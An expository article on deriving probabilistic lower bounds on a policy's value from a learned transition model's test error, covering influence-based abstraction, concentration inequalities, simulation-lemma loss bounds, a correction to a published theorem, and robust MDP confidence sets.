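# From a learned model's test error to guarantees on policy value

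## Learned models, policy value and what a guarantee says

Sequential decision making is the study of how an agent should act when each action changes the situation in which it takes the next one. Many methods plan with a model, a rule that gives the probabilities of what follows each action. When those probabilities are unknown or would take too long to compute, engineers fit a model to data and plan with that instead. They usually evaluate the model by its test error, the size of its mistakes on data kept out of training (the held-out set, or test set). But whoever deploys the agent cares about how much reward it will collect, and test error is not measured in units of reward. Relating the two requires an argument that should end in a statement such as "with probability at least 95%, this policy's value is at least v".

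### Decision processes and value

A decision process runs in steps. At step t the environment has a state s, the agent takes an action a and receives a reward R(s, a), and the environment moves to a next state s′ with probability T(s′ | s, a). These probabilities make up the transition distribution. An episode lasts h steps, and h is the horizon. A policy, written π, is a rule that assigns an action to whatever the agent has observed so far. Its value is the total reward it earns in the true environment, averaged over all the ways an episode can turn out:

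V(π) = E[r₁ + r₂ + … + rₕ]

Here r₁ is the reward at the first step, and E is the average over every chance event, from the starting state onward. If no reward is larger in size than |R|, every value lies between −h|R| and h|R|. *A Sufficient Statistic for Influence in Structured Multiagent Environments* (Oliehoek, Witwicki and Kaelbling, 2019) covers a more general version, in which the agent sees only noisy signals of the state and a discount factor γ can shrink later rewards. Over a finite horizon, γ is commonly set to 1, which gives the plain sum above.

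Let V* be the value of the best policy, and let π̂ be the policy with the highest predicted value in the learned model. The value loss is V* − V(π̂), where both terms are values in the true environment. The model's predicted value for π̂ is often higher than V(π̂), because a planner that picks the policy with the highest prediction tends to favour policies whose value the model overstates.

### The rover and the satellite

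An agent seldom needs a model of the whole environment to plan well. In an example from Oliehoek and colleagues, a waiter may need only a rough idea of how long the food will take, not the details of how the cook prepares it. Their method, influence-based abstraction, keeps a small local part of the environment, including everything that directly affects the agent's observations and rewards, and replaces the rest with a prediction of its effect on the local part.

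Congeduti (2026), in *Learning Local Abstractions in Complex Decision-Making Systems*, illustrates the method with a planetary rover, an example from joint work with Mey and Oliehoek. The rover receives a positive reward for reaching a target site and a penalty each time it fails to step forward. A satellite sometimes supplies a route plan, which makes a successful step more likely. The satellite's decisions may depend on its battery charge, and it may have other rovers to serve. The rover can observe its own position and whether a plan was available, but not the satellite's charge or other commitments.

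The local state, x, consists of the rover's position and whether a plan is available. The outside influence, y, is the satellite's decision whether to send a plan, because this is the only external variable that acts directly on the local state. The battery affects the local state only through that decision. To predict y, the rover needs the local history, d (called the d-set in the source papers), which records when plans were available. This record is the rover's only evidence about what the satellite is likely to do next. Past positions don't improve the prediction, so d leaves them out.

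The true influence I(y | d) is the probability that the satellite sends a plan, or does not, after the history d. It fits into the small model as follows:

T(x′ | x, d, a) = Σ_y T(x′ | x, y, a) · I(y | d)

The planner works out what would happen to the rover if a plan came and if none came, then weights the two cases by their probabilities. Oliehoek and colleagues prove that, with the exact I, the best policy in the small model is also a best policy in the full environment, so long as every other agent (here, the satellite) keeps to a fixed policy.

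I is hard to compute. After twenty steps the plan record has twenty yes-or-no entries, so there are 2²⁰ possible histories, a little over a million, and we have to compute a probability for each. The number of histories doubles with each further step. Computing each probability also requires inference about a satellite whose battery and other tasks nobody on the ground can see. The number of histories grows faster when variables have more than two values. In Congeduti's traffic example, where the local history records the number of cars on a road, it grows as the largest possible number of cars raised to the power h.

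So engineers learn an approximation, Î. They run a simulator of the full environment for a limited number of episodes under some exploratory policy and record the pairs of d and y. They then train a predictor on these pairs, usually a recurrent neural network, which reads a sequence one step at a time and keeps a running summary. Finally, they replace I with Î in the formula and do all the planning in the small model. If the local dynamics are exact, as this line of work assumes, Î is the only part of the small model that can be wrong.

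Planning in the small model is faster. In *Influence-Augmented Online Planning for Complex Environments*, He, Suau and Oliehoek (2020) tested this on a game in which 5 to 129 agents around a table compete for chairs. They trained the predictor on 1,000 episodes from the full simulator and gave the planner 1,000 simulated episodes per move. Planning in the small model earned about as much reward as planning in the full one, and took far less time in games with many agents. A small model that guessed the neighbours' choices at random did significantly worse, so learning the influence helped. When they fixed the planning time per move instead of the number of simulations, the small model performed better in a complex environment because the planner could run many more simulations. A table in *Online Planning in POMDPs with Self-Improving Simulators* (2022) labels the full simulator "accurate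 & slow" and the small one "approximate & fast".

Suau, He and colleagues (2022), in *Influence-Augmented Local Simulators*, applied the idea to deep reinforcement learning, where a neural network learns a policy from simulated experience. Their policies trained in a fraction of the usual time and performed as well as policies trained on the full simulator. They also describe how, if an engineer models one intersection of a large city and ignores the rest, the controller can do very well in the simulator and poorly on the street, because the traffic flowing in is different. They acknowledge that the proof of optimality no longer applies when the simulator uses Î. Without a proven bound, it is then unknown how much a given error in Î can reduce the policy's value.

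### Measuring the distance between two predictions

Suppose that after a particular history the satellite sends a plan with probability 0.7, but the learned model predicts 0.6. There are several ways to measure this error.

The L1 distance adds up the absolute differences in probability over all outcomes: |0.7 − 0.6| + |0.3 − 0.4| = 0.2. It is 0 when the two distributions are identical and 2 when they have no outcome in common. Total variation is half the L1 distance, here 0.1, and equals the largest difference between the probabilities the two distributions assign to the same event. Some papers use L1 and others use total variation, which is often the only reason their bounds differ by a factor of 2.

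KL divergence is the expected log-ratio of true to predicted probability. With natural logarithms it comes to

0.7 · ln(0.7/0.6) + 0.3 · ln(0.3/0.4) ≈ 0.0216

KL divergence is zero only when the two distributions are the same. Unlike the L1 distance, it has no upper bound. A model that gives probability 0 to something that can happen has infinite KL divergence. The order of the distributions also matters, and swapping them in this example gives 0.0226.

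Both measures need the true probabilities, but a test set contains only outcomes, such as whether a plan came in a given episode. Log loss (or cross-entropy) can be computed from those outcomes. It is the average negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to what happened. Over a very long run of satellites behaving as above, the model's log loss would settle at −0.7 · ln 0.6 − 0.3 · ln 0.4 ≈ 0.632. Even a perfect model would score 0.611, because the satellite's choice is partly random. The difference, 0.0216, is the KL divergence. Training on log loss therefore reduces the KL divergence, which is why Suau and colleagues and others use it for Î. But the KL divergence can't be calculated from a measured log loss alone, because the perfect model's score is unknown.

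A more direct way to use the test set is to count how often the satellite sent a plan after the history d, across the N held-out episodes in which d occurred. These observed frequencies are the empirical distribution, I_N(y | d). If the satellite sent a plan in 680 of 1,000 episodes, the empirical probability of a plan is 0.68, and the L1 distance between I_N and the learned model, which gives a plan probability 0.6, is 0.16. Anyone with the data can compute this distance, but not the true one, which is 0.2.

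### From test error to policy value

A guarantee has to connect three quantities: the measured test error (Î against the held-out data), the true model error (Î against I), and the value of the policy. The step from the measured error to the true one is statistical, because a test set is a random sample and may be unrepresentative. The step from the true error to value involves no sampling. It starts from a bound on the error of Î and works out mathematically how far the errors of h successive predictions can add up in the total reward.

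*Sample Complexity with a Generative Model*, a university lecture on reinforcement learning by Jamieson, follows a similar chain for a model built directly from observed frequencies. With enough samples at every state and action, the frequencies are accurate in L1 distance, so the predicted values of all policies are simultaneously accurate to within some ε. The policy that looks best in the model is then at most 2ε worse than the best one, because the prediction may be up to ε too high for the chosen policy and up to ε too low for the best. The same accuracy yields the kind of statement quoted at the start. If the model predicts a value of 8 for a policy and the prediction is accurate to within 1, the policy's true value is at least 7.

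The statistical step relies on concentration inequalities, which bound the probability that a sample quantity lies far from its true value. The most common is Hoeffding's inequality. Let X₁, …, X_N be independent draws from the same distribution with mean μ, all of them between a and b. Then, for any δ between 0 and 1, with probability at least 1 − δ,

|(X₁ + … + X_N)/N − μ| ≤ (b − a) · √( ln(2/δ) / (2N) )

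The inequality holds for any distribution with the given range. For the rover, let each X be 1 if the satellite sent a plan after the history d and 0 if it did not, with one draw from each of 1,000 separate episodes. At δ = 0.05 the right-hand side is √(ln 40 / 2000) ≈ 0.043, so an observed frequency of 0.68 puts the true probability between 0.637 and 0.723. With only two outcomes, an error of 0.043 in one probability is an error of 0.086 in L1 distance. The learned model is 0.16 from the observed frequencies, so it is at most 0.246 from the true distribution. The actual distance is 0.2. Halving the margin takes four times as many episodes.

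That covers one history, but a planner uses predictions for all of them, and the more intervals we compute, the more likely it is that at least one misses. The union bound says that the probability that any of several failures occurs is at most the sum of their probabilities, whether or not the failures are independent. After ten steps, the rover's plan record has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible forms. If each interval fails with probability 0.05, the sum is about 51, which is useless as a bound because a probability can't exceed 1. To keep the total failure probability to at most 0.05, we give each history a failure probability of 0.05/1,024. This replaces ln(2/δ) with ln(2 · 1,024/δ) in Hoeffding's inequality, and at 1,000 samples per history the margin grows from 0.043 to 0.073.

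The margin grows only slightly when the number of claims increases a thousandfold, because it depends on the logarithm of that number. Collecting enough samples is the harder part. A thousand samples for each of 1,024 histories requires over a million episodes even if all the histories occur equally often, and some may hardly ever occur, which would require many more.

### What the probability covers

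In a statement that holds "with probability at least 1 − δ", the probability refers to the draw of the data. If a thousand teams each collect their own held-out episodes from the same environment and use them to compute a lower bound v on the same policy's value, then at δ = 0.05, on average at least 950 of them will get a v that is below that value. The others will get a false bound, and they may see no sign of the error in their data. The guarantee also doesn't limit how far their v can exceed the policy's value.

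V(π) is an average over episodes, so a rover whose policy has a value of at least 7 can still earn 2 in a single episode. The 95% is not the probability that the value exceeds v given the data a team has. That would be a Bayesian statement and would need a prior, a view on which environments were plausible before any data came in. The guarantee also applies only to the environment that produced the data. If the satellite's operators change its software, the true influence I becomes a different distribution, and a guarantee computed from the old test set does not cover it.

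Hoeffding's inequality requires the function being averaged to be fixed before anyone looks at the sample. Jamieson warns against applying it to the value function of a policy computed from the same sample, because that function depends on the draws it is averaged over. A held-out set avoids this problem as long as it isn't used to compute or choose the policy.

Researchers have built guarantees on policy value in four main ways. The first bounds the largest L1 distance between Î and I over all local histories, and converts this into a bound on the value loss. The second collects every model that the data leave plausible into a confidence set, and bounds the policy's value under the least favourable one. The third bounds only the part of the model's error that changes predicted value. The fourth bounds the policy's value directly from the rewards in recorded episodes, without relying on the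 model's accuracy.

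## Bounding the model's largest error

The first approach requires the model to be nearly right in every situation the agent could meet. Its predicted value is then nearly right for every policy, including policies nobody has tried. The guarantee depends on the rewards only through their largest size, and it holds for any planning method that finds the best policy in the model. If the rover's operators choose a new target site and the satellite behaves as before, what they know about the error of Î still applies, and they need no new data. But a single bad prediction, perhaps after a history that rarely occurs, sets the bound for every policy.

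### The simulation lemma

Kearns and Singh (2002), in *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time*, designed an agent that learns about an unknown environment by acting in it. The agent needs a rule for when it has visited a state often enough to trust its own statistics. They call a model an α-approximation of the environment if every expected reward and every single transition probability in it is within α of the true one. Their simulation lemma gives an α that is small enough. With S states, h steps and a largest possible return of G, an α of the order of

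(η / (S·h·G))²

ensures that the model's predicted value for any policy is within η of the true value. This is the version for discounted rewards, with h large enough that later rewards hardly count. For average reward per step, the lemma covers only policies whose average settles down within about h steps.

The proof separates the paths an episode can take into those that include a rare transition, meaning one whose true probability is at most a threshold β, and those that don't. The rare transitions out of any state have a total probability of at most βS, so the chance of taking one within h steps is at most βSh. Each rare transition has probability at most α + β in the model, so the chance of taking one in the model within h steps is at most (α + β)Sh. Since no path returns more than G, the paths that include a rare transition contribute at most (α + 2β)ShG to the difference between the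 true and the predicted value.

On every other path, each transition has a true probability above β, so an error of α is a relative error of at most α/β. A path's probability is the product of its h transition probabilities, so the model's estimate of it is between (1 − α/β)^h and (1 + α/β)^h times the true value. Lowering β makes the first group of paths matter less but loosens this bound for the second group. Kearns and Singh set β = √α as a compromise, which is why the lemma contains a square.

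Because of that square, the number of visits needed to each state grows with the fourth power of ShG/η, since estimating a probability to within α takes on the order of 1/α² samples. Ten times as many states means 10,000 times as many visits to each one. Kearns and Singh only wanted to show that the number is polynomial, meaning that it doesn't grow exponentially with the number of states or steps, and the lemma is good enough for that.

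### Adding up errors over a finite horizon

Much of the looseness in the guarantee comes from checking the model one probability at a time. In *Loss Bounds for Uncertain Transition Probabilities in Markov Decision Processes*, Mastin and Jaillet instead measure the error of the whole transition distribution at once. Their planner works backwards from the last step to compute the best policy for the estimated probabilities, then runs it in the true environment. They assume that rewards lie between 0 and R̄ and that, for every step, state and action, the estimated distribution is within κ of the true one in total variation.

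The value loss is at most the sum of two errors. The first is the gap between the best policy's true value and the model's estimate of the best value. The second is the gap between that estimate and the true value of the model's policy.

Let f_t be the largest gap of the first kind over all states at step t. A prediction that is off by κ can at worst shift probability κ from the worst next state to the best one. That misjudges the value by at most κ times the most reward still to come, which we can call M_t. The errors from later steps come on top:

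f_t ≤ κ · M_t + (1 − κ) · f_{t+1}

The factor 1 − κ appears because the shifted probability lands on a state that already has the highest possible value, so the model can't overrate that state as well. Mastin and Jaillet allow for a final reward that depends on where the episode ends, so up to hR̄ can still come after the first step, (h − 1)R̄ after the second, and so on down to R̄. If we ignore the factor 1 − κ, the total is κR̄(1 + 2 + … + h), or κR̄h(h + 1)/2. The second gap obeys the same inequality, so the two together give

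V* − V(π̂) ≤ κ · R̄ · h(h + 1)

The horizon h is squared because the model makes h predictions, and each can misjudge up to h steps' worth of reward. The lecture notes *Model approximation* (2024) use the same split into two gaps for discounted rewards with no final step, where 1/(1 − γ)² replaces h². In Jamieson's lecture, the simulation lemma is an exact equation in which the gap between a policy's true and predicted value equals the sum over time of the model's errors, weighted by the values of the states they concern. A bound in terms of the largest error replaces those values with the most extreme ones possible.

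Without further assumptions, there is little room for improvement. Mastin and Jaillet construct an example in which the agent chooses between path A and path B. At each step on A, the agent has probability κ of stopping with the largest reward still available, but the model gives that probability to stopping with nothing. On B, the model makes the opposite mistake. Path A also pays smaller rewards along the way, chosen so that the two paths tie in the model. A tiny bonus for B then tips the planner towards a path that is worth almost nothing. The loss comes as close as one likes to

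(2R̄/κ) · [κ(h + 1) − 1 + (1 − κ)^(h+1)]

which is the bound they get by keeping the factor 1 − κ, and is close to κR̄h(h + 1) when κ is small. The example works for horizons up to (1 − κ)/κ. It needs a model that errs by the full κ at every step and always in the harmful direction, and Mastin and Jaillet remark that such cases are unlikely to arise in practice.

### From the satellite's decision to the rover's reward

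Congeduti, Mey and Oliehoek (2020), in *Loss Bounds for Approximate Influence-Based Abstraction*, apply this result to small models like the rover's. A state of the small model is a pair (x, d), the local state together with the local history. Mastin and Jaillet let the set of states differ from step to step, which matters here because d gets longer as the episode goes on. Congeduti and colleagues quote the bound in this form:

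V* − V(π̂) ≤ 2h²|R| · max ‖T − T̂‖₁

Here T̂ is the learned model's transition distribution, ‖·‖₁ is the L1 distance, and the maximum is over all steps, local states, histories and actions. This bound is looser than Mastin and Jaillet's original. If rewards can be as low as −|R|, we can add |R| to all of them, which gives a range from 0 to 2|R| and leaves every value loss unchanged. Total variation is half the L1 distance, so their bound becomes h(h + 1)|R| times the L1 error, where h(h + 1) is at most 2h².

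The next step is to replace the transition error with the error of Î, since that is what the engineers trained. Because the local dynamics are exact, the two small models differ only in the influence:

T(x′ | x, d, a) − T̂(x′ | x, d, a) = Σ_y T(x′ | x, y, a) · [I(y | d) − Î(y | d)]

We take absolute values on both sides and sum over all next local states x′. For each y, the probabilities T(x′ | x, y, a) sum to 1, so the right-hand side is at most Σ_y |I(y | d) − Î(y | d)|. The transition error is therefore never larger than the influence error (Lemma 1 of Congeduti and colleagues).

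The transition error can be smaller than the prediction's L1 error. In the earlier example, the model predicted 0.6 and the true probability was 0.7, an L1 error of 0.2. If every plan arrives, the rover's local state shows exactly what the satellite did, so the transition error is also 0.2. If half the plans were lost, the rover would receive one with probability 0.35 and the model would predict 0.30, so the transition error would be 0.1.

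Together, the two steps give their Theorem 2:

V* − V(π̂) ≤ 2h²|R| · max ‖I(· | d) − Î(· | d)‖₁

where the maximum is now over all steps and histories only. In the version of the rover problem that Congeduti and colleagues used, an episode has six steps, reaching the target earns 10 and each failed move costs 0.5. So h = 6 and |R| = 10, and the multiplier 2h²|R| is 720. If the largest influence error is 0.01, the value loss is at most 7.2. An error of 0.2 gives a bound of 144, which is useless, because values between −60 and 60 can't differ by more than 120. In general, the theorem is informative only if the largest L1 error is below 1/h.

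The theorem is also useful when several agents plan at once. A set of policies is a Nash equilibrium if no agent can gain by changing its own policy while the others keep theirs. Suppose each agent's policy is the best one in its own small model, and every model's influence error is at most ε₁. Then, as Congeduti and colleagues point out, no agent can gain more than 2h²|R|ε₁ by switching policies. An engineer can check these conditions one small model at a time, without solving the whole system. The other agents' policies must be fixed, but a fixed policy may depend on everything its agent has seen, so it can be a learning algorithm.

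Training on log loss reduces the KL divergence, and Pinsker's inequality connects this to the L1 distance, which is at most √(2 · KL). For the satellite, the KL divergence of 0.0216 gives √0.0432 ≈ 0.208, only slightly above the true L1 distance of 0.2. Substituting this into Theorem 2 gives

V* − V(π̂) ≤ 2h²|R| · max √(2 · KL(I(· | d) ‖ Î(· | d)))

So the bound shrinks to zero as the largest KL divergence does, and Congeduti and colleagues conclude that log loss is a suitable training objective. But the square root makes the bound shrink slowly. To guarantee that the rover loses at most 1, the KL divergence would have to be below about one millionth after every history. The bound also depends on the largest KL divergence, whereas training lowers the average over the histories in the data. Congeduti and colleagues expect a low average to go with a low maximum in many problems, but they don't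 prove it.

### Replacing the true influence with test data

Theorem 2 needs the true influence I, but a test set supplies only the empirical distribution I_N, so we need to know how far I_N is likely to be from I. Congeduti and colleagues take the answer from Tsachy Weissman and colleagues, who proved in 2003 that for a distribution p over k outcomes, and the frequencies p_N in N independent draws from it,

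P(‖p − p_N‖₁ ≥ ε) ≤ (2^k − 2) · exp(−Nε²/2)

The 2^k comes from counting events. An event is any set of outcomes, and k outcomes form 2^k sets, because each outcome is either in a set or out of it. Since the L1 distance is twice the largest difference over events, an L1 distance of at least ε means that there must be some event A whose observed frequency exceeds its true probability by at least ε/2. (If the frequency of A is too low by that much, the frequency of its complement is too high by the same amount, so it is enough to look at excesses.)

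For one event, the one-sided form of Hoeffding's inequality bounds the probability of such an excess by exp(−2N(ε/2)²) = exp(−Nε²/2). The union bound then sums this over 2^k − 2 events. The empty set and the full set are excluded because their frequencies are always 0 and 1, so neither can have an excess.

With two outcomes, 2^k − 2 is 2, and the inequality is just Hoeffding's for the frequency of plans. The advantage shows with more outcomes. The number of samples needed is

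N = 2 · ln((2^k − 2)/δ) / ε²

and because the logarithm of 2^k is about 0.69k, N grows roughly in proportion to k. Suppose there are 10 outcomes and we want an L1 error of at most 0.1 with probability 95%. The formula gives just under 2,000 samples. If we instead applied Hoeffding's inequality to each outcome separately and demanded an accuracy of 0.01 for each, we would need about 30,000.

Even when the number of samples needed grows only in proportion to k, it can become too large, because k is the number of possible combinations of values. If ten separate yes-or-no variables affect the agent from outside, k is 2¹⁰ = 1,024, and the same accuracy takes about 143,000 samples per history.

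*Concentration Inequalities for the Empirical Distribution of Discrete Distributions* (Mardia, Jiao, Weissman and colleagues, 2018) restates the inequality in full, with an exponent that is larger if the true distribution is lopsided. For a satellite that sends a plan only 1% of the time, this cuts the number of samples needed by more than half, but an engineer would have to know in advance how lopsided the true distribution is. The paper also replaces 2^k − 2 with a smaller factor. This helps when the number of outcomes is comparable to the number of samples, as in the paper's plot with 100 outcomes and 90 samples. It makes no difference for the rover.

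All of this requires a finite set of outcomes. Suppose the outside influence is a continuous quantity, such as the exact time at which a car arrives. The observed frequencies put all their probability on the N values in the sample, which have probability zero under the true distribution. The L1 distance is then 2, its maximum, no matter how much data there is. *Robustness to Model Approximation, Empirical Model Learning, and Sample Complexity* (Zhou, Song and Yüksel, 2024) instead uses the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far probability must be moved to turn one distribution into the other, so nearby values count as nearly the same. This approach assumes that costs and transition probabilities change smoothly with the state.

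Two more steps lead from Weissman's inequality to a statement about Î. By the triangle inequality, the distance from I to Î is at most the distance through any third point:

‖I − Î‖₁ ≤ ‖I_N − Î‖₁ + ‖I − I_N‖₁

An engineer can compute the first term on the right from the test set, and Weissman's inequality bounds the second. This has to hold for every history at every step. Let |D| be the number of possible histories at the last step, where there are the most. Over h steps there are at most h|D| histories, so if the test set contains at least N samples for each, the probability that any of the observed distributions is off by ε or more is at most

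h|D| · (2^k − 2) · exp(−Nε²/2)

Otherwise, the largest true error of Î is at most the largest measured error plus ε.

### A slip in the printed theorem

The only thing left is to put this into Theorem 2. Congeduti and colleagues state the result as their Theorem 3. With probability at least 1 − h|D|(2^k − 2)exp(−Nε²/2),

V* − V(π̂) ≤ 2h²|R| · max ‖I_N − Î‖₁ + ε

This doesn't follow from their proof. The proof shows that the influence error is at most the measured error plus ε, and Theorem 2 multiplies the whole influence error by 2h²|R|. The ε belongs inside the brackets:

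V* − V(π̂) ≤ 2h²|R| · (max ‖I_N − Î‖₁ + ε)

So the slack in value, the amount added to allow for the randomness of the test set, is 2h²|R|ε and not ε.

The printed version can't be right because its units don't match. It adds ε, a distance between probability distributions, to an amount of reward. If an engineer uses the observed frequencies as the model instead of a neural network, the measured error is zero, and the printed theorem would limit the value loss to ε. Multiplying all rewards by 1,000 would make every value loss 1,000 times larger, but the printed limit would stay at ε with the same probability.

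The correction leaves Theorem 2 and the KL version untouched, but it changes the amount of data completely. Take the rover with h = 6, |R| = 10, two outcomes and δ = 0.05. At the last step the plan record has six yes-or-no entries, so |D| = 2⁶ = 64. The factor in front of the exponential is 6 · 64 · 2 = 768, and setting the failure probability to 0.05 gives

N = 2 · ln(768/0.05) / ε² ≈ 19.28/ε²

Suppose we can tolerate a slack of 1 in value, a tenth of the reward for reaching the target. In the printed theorem, this means ε = 1, and 20 samples per history are enough. In the corrected theorem, 720ε = 1, so ε = 1/720 and N ≈ 19.28 · 518,400, or about ten million samples per history. Each episode supplies only one full-length history, so covering 64 full-length histories would take about 640 million test episodes, and more if some histories are less common than others.

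It makes little difference how carefully we count the histories. Earlier steps have shorter records, and the true total is 2 + 4 + … + 64 = 126 instead of 6 · 64 = 384. Using 126 brings N down to 8.8 million. Even if there were only one history to check, N would be 3.8 million. Nearly all of the cost comes from the multiplier 720, which enters as a square. If η is the slack we can tolerate in value, the corrected requirement is

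N = 8h⁴|R|² · ln(h|D|(2^k − 2)/δ) / η²

N includes a factor of the fourth power of the horizon. With twelve steps instead of six, the rover would need about 240 million samples for each of 4,096 histories. A smaller multiplier reduces N more than a better count does. Mastin and Jaillet's original bound, applied to rewards between −0.5 and 10, has a multiplier of about 220 instead of 720, which reduces N for the six-step rover to about 940,000. Keeping the multiplier of 720 but accepting a slack of 10 reduces N to about 100,000.

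For comparison, Congeduti and colleagues trained their network for this problem on 10,000 samples. If a test set of that size covered the 64 full-length histories evenly, each would have about 156 samples. The corrected slack would then be about 253, more than twice the largest possible value loss.

### Histories nobody can sample

Congeduti and colleagues describe Theorem 3 as a first step towards bounds for practical use. They acknowledge that the maximum runs over exponentially many histories and that the theorem requires N samples for each. They say that N has to exceed the logarithm of h|D|2^k, which is only about 7 for the rover. That expression depends correctly on the number of histories, but it omits ε and therefore the factor of h⁴|R|² that makes the required N so large.

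They also think the maximum is often too pessimistic, because it treats the agent as making its worst possible prediction at every step, while a real agent would rarely, if ever, encounter its worst history. They would like to replace the maximum with an average over histories, but leave this to future work.

For some histories, no amount of simulation will produce N samples. In one variant of the rover problem, the satellite sends a plan exactly when its battery is below a threshold. A rule like this can make some plan records impossible. Impossible records can't affect the policy's value, so it would be reasonable to leave them out of the maximum. But we can't tell from a test set whether a missing record is impossible or just rare.

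The requirement also undercuts the reason for learning Î. Engineers train a network because it may predict well after a history it has never seen, by treating that history like similar ones. The bound in Theorem 3 doesn't account for this ability to generalise, since it depends on checking each history against that history's own samples. An engineer with ten million samples for every history would not need a network, because the observed frequencies would already be an accurate model. Their measured error would be zero, so no other choice of Î could get a smaller bound from the theorem.

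## Planning against every model the data allow

The first approach uses the largest error to set the bound for every policy, while the second keeps a separate margin of error for each situation. All the models that fit within these margins form a confidence set, and the engineer reports the policy's value in the least favourable one as the guarantee. If a plan record never appeared in the data, the set allows any prediction after it. But if the rover's policy meets that record at most 1% of the time in every model in the set, and at most 20 units of reward depend on what follows, the missing data lower the guarantee by at most 0.2 units.

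Let C be the confidence set, and V_M(π) the value of policy π in model M. The guarantee is

v = min over M in C of V_M(π)

If C contains the true model, V(π) is one of the values in this minimum, so v can't exceed it. The guarantee therefore fails only if C misses the true model, which doesn't depend on π. Lu and Yi (2026) point out in *Learning Chance-Constrained MDPs with Bellman Distributional Certificates* that one such set covers every policy, including one chosen after seeing the data. So an engineer can search for the policy with the highest v and still trust v as a lower bound. The same set also bounds the value loss, because V* is at most the highest value that any policy reaches in any model in C.

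The set can be centred on a trained network's predictions or on the observed frequencies. In the earlier example with 680 plans in 1,000 episodes, the bound on the network's error puts the probability of a plan between 0.477 and 0.723. The interval around the observed frequency, 0.637 to 0.723, lies inside that range. Most work on this approach uses the frequencies and no network.

### One step of robust value iteration

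Suilen, Badings and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, describe the calculation as a game. The agent chooses actions to maximise its reward, and an adversary, usually called nature, chooses transition probabilities from the set to minimise it. The planner works backwards from the last step, as in ordinary planning, but takes the worst case each time:

V_t(s) = R(s, a) + min over p in C(s, a) of Σ_s′ p(s′) · V_{t+1}(s′)

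Here a is the policy's action in state s, and C(s, a) is the set of transition distributions that the data allow for that state and action. To find the best policy instead of evaluating a given one, the planner picks the action that maximizes the right-hand side.

In an interval model, C(s, a) contains every distribution whose probabilities each lie in a given interval. Suppose the rover's next move can leave it on firm ground, on gravel or in sand, where its expected future reward is 10, 6 or 0. In 1,000 trials, these outcomes occurred with frequencies 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Hoeffding's inequality, with a failure probability of 0.05 shared among the three outcomes, gives each frequency a margin of about 0.05. Under the observed frequencies, the expected reward is 6.8.

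The adversary starts with every probability at its lower end, which gives 0.45, 0.25 and 0.15. These add up to 0.85, so it has 0.15 left to assign. It adds 0.10 to sand, the worst outcome, which brings sand to its upper end of 0.25, and adds the other 0.05 to gravel. The worst distribution is then 0.45, 0.30 and 0.25, with a value of 6.3.

An L1 ball contains every distribution within a given L1 distance of the observed frequencies, and Weissman's inequality gives the radius. The adversary moves probability equal to half the radius from the best outcome to the worst, because the L1 distance counts moved probability twice, once where it is removed and once where it is added. With 1,000 samples and three outcomes, the radius is about 0.1, so the adversary moves 0.05 from firm ground to sand and the value is again 6.3. For two or three outcomes, the ball and the Hoeffding intervals are the same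 set.

The intervals and the ball differ when a step has more than two outcomes. With ten outcomes and 1,000 samples, each interval has a margin of 0.055, while the ball lets the adversary move 0.07 of probability in total. If only one outcome is bad, the intervals limit the damage better. If five outcomes are good, five are bad and all are about equally common, the ball is much tighter, because the intervals let the adversary move 0.055 to each bad outcome, about 0.27 in total. Meggendorfer, Weininger and Wienhöft (2024), in *What Are the Odds?*, prefer intervals, partly because an engineer can break a step with many outcomes into a chain of two-outcome steps, where the ball has no advantage.

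### Three intervals for one probability

Hoeffding's inequality uses only the fact that each outcome counts as 0 or 1, so its margin is the same whatever the frequency. There are at least two ways to use more of the information in the data.

The empirical Bernstein interval uses the sample variance, which is small when an outcome is very rare or very common. A standard form has the margin

√( 2·u·ln(4/δ)/n ) + 7·ln(4/δ) / (3(n − 1))

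where u is the sample variance and n the number of trials. The Clopper–Pearson interval uses the binomial distribution itself. For 400 successes in 1,000 trials at 95%, the lower end is the probability at which 400 or more successes would have a chance of exactly 2.5%, and the upper end is the probability at which 400 or fewer would. Statisticians call this interval exact, but Meggendorfer and colleagues note that it is still cautious, because it covers the true probability more often than it has to for many values of that probability.

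| 95% interval | 400 successes in 1,000 | 10 successes in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Hoeffding | 0.357 to 0.443 | 0 to 0.053 |
| Empirical Bernstein | 0.344 to 0.456 | 0 to 0.030 |
| Clopper–Pearson | 0.369 to 0.431 | 0.005 to 0.018 |

For 400 successes, Hoeffding's inequality would need nearly twice as many trials to match Clopper–Pearson. The Bernstein interval is the widest, because the variance is close to its maximum and the second term of the margin adds about 0.01. For the rare outcome, the Bernstein interval is narrower than Hoeffding's but wider than Clopper–Pearson's. Meggendorfer and colleagues also find that methods which estimate the variance help only when the probability is well away from one half and the sample is large. All three intervals are valid for a sample size fixed in advance, so recomputing them as data arrive requires a correction.

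### Two steps in a row

Suppose the rover has to cross two stretches of ground, one after the other, and earns 10 if it crosses both. It succeeded in 400 of 1,000 trials on each stretch. The predicted value is 0.4 · 0.4 · 10 = 1.6.

Both intervals have to be right at once, so we give each a failure probability of 0.025. Hoeffding's margin grows from 0.043 to 0.047, and the lower end of each interval is 0.353. Working backwards, the rover's guaranteed value is 0.353 · 10 = 3.53 once it has crossed the first stretch, and 0.353 · 3.53 ≈ 1.25 at the start. With Clopper–Pearson, the lower ends are 0.365 and the guaranteed value at the start is 1.33.

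Mastin and Jaillet instead multiply the largest error by the maximum reward still to come. If all we know is that no single reward exceeds 10, that maximum is 20 for the first step and 10 for the second. An error of 0.047 could then lower the value by about 1.4, which leaves a guarantee of only 0.2 from the same data and Hoeffding margins.

The robust calculation lowered the value by only 0.35. On the first stretch, the adversary turns success into failure with probability 0.047, but success there is worth 4 in the model, not 20. On the second stretch 10 is at stake, but the rover gets that far only 40% of the time. Each error on its own lowers the value by about 0.19. Unlike the single constant, the robust bound uses both the model's structure and the policy. It can never be worse than the constant when both start from the same margins, because the constant has to hold for every model in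 the set.

However, each uncertain probability needs its own interval, and all the intervals share one failure probability, so each interval gets wider as their number grows. With a million intervals and 1,000 samples for each, Hoeffding's margin is 0.094. Some intervals are unnecessary. *Robust Counterfactuals for Markov Decision Processes under Statistical and Causal Uncertainties* (2026) gives no share of the failure probability to transitions with only one possible outcome. A step with two outcomes needs only one interval because the probabilities add up to 1. Meggendorfer and colleagues also leave out transitions that can't affect the result, such as the alternatives in a state where one action is certain to reach the goal. Together with better intervals, these reductions cut the number of samples they needed by up to a factor of 100.

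### When the worst cases contradict each other

The backward calculation lets the adversary choose separately at every state and action. Sets of models that allow this are called rectangular. Grand-Clément (2026) explains in *Robust Markov Decision Processes* how rectangularity lets us compute robust policies with much the same algorithms we use for ordinary policies. Without rectangularity, finding the best robust policy is NP-hard in general, so no efficient method is known.

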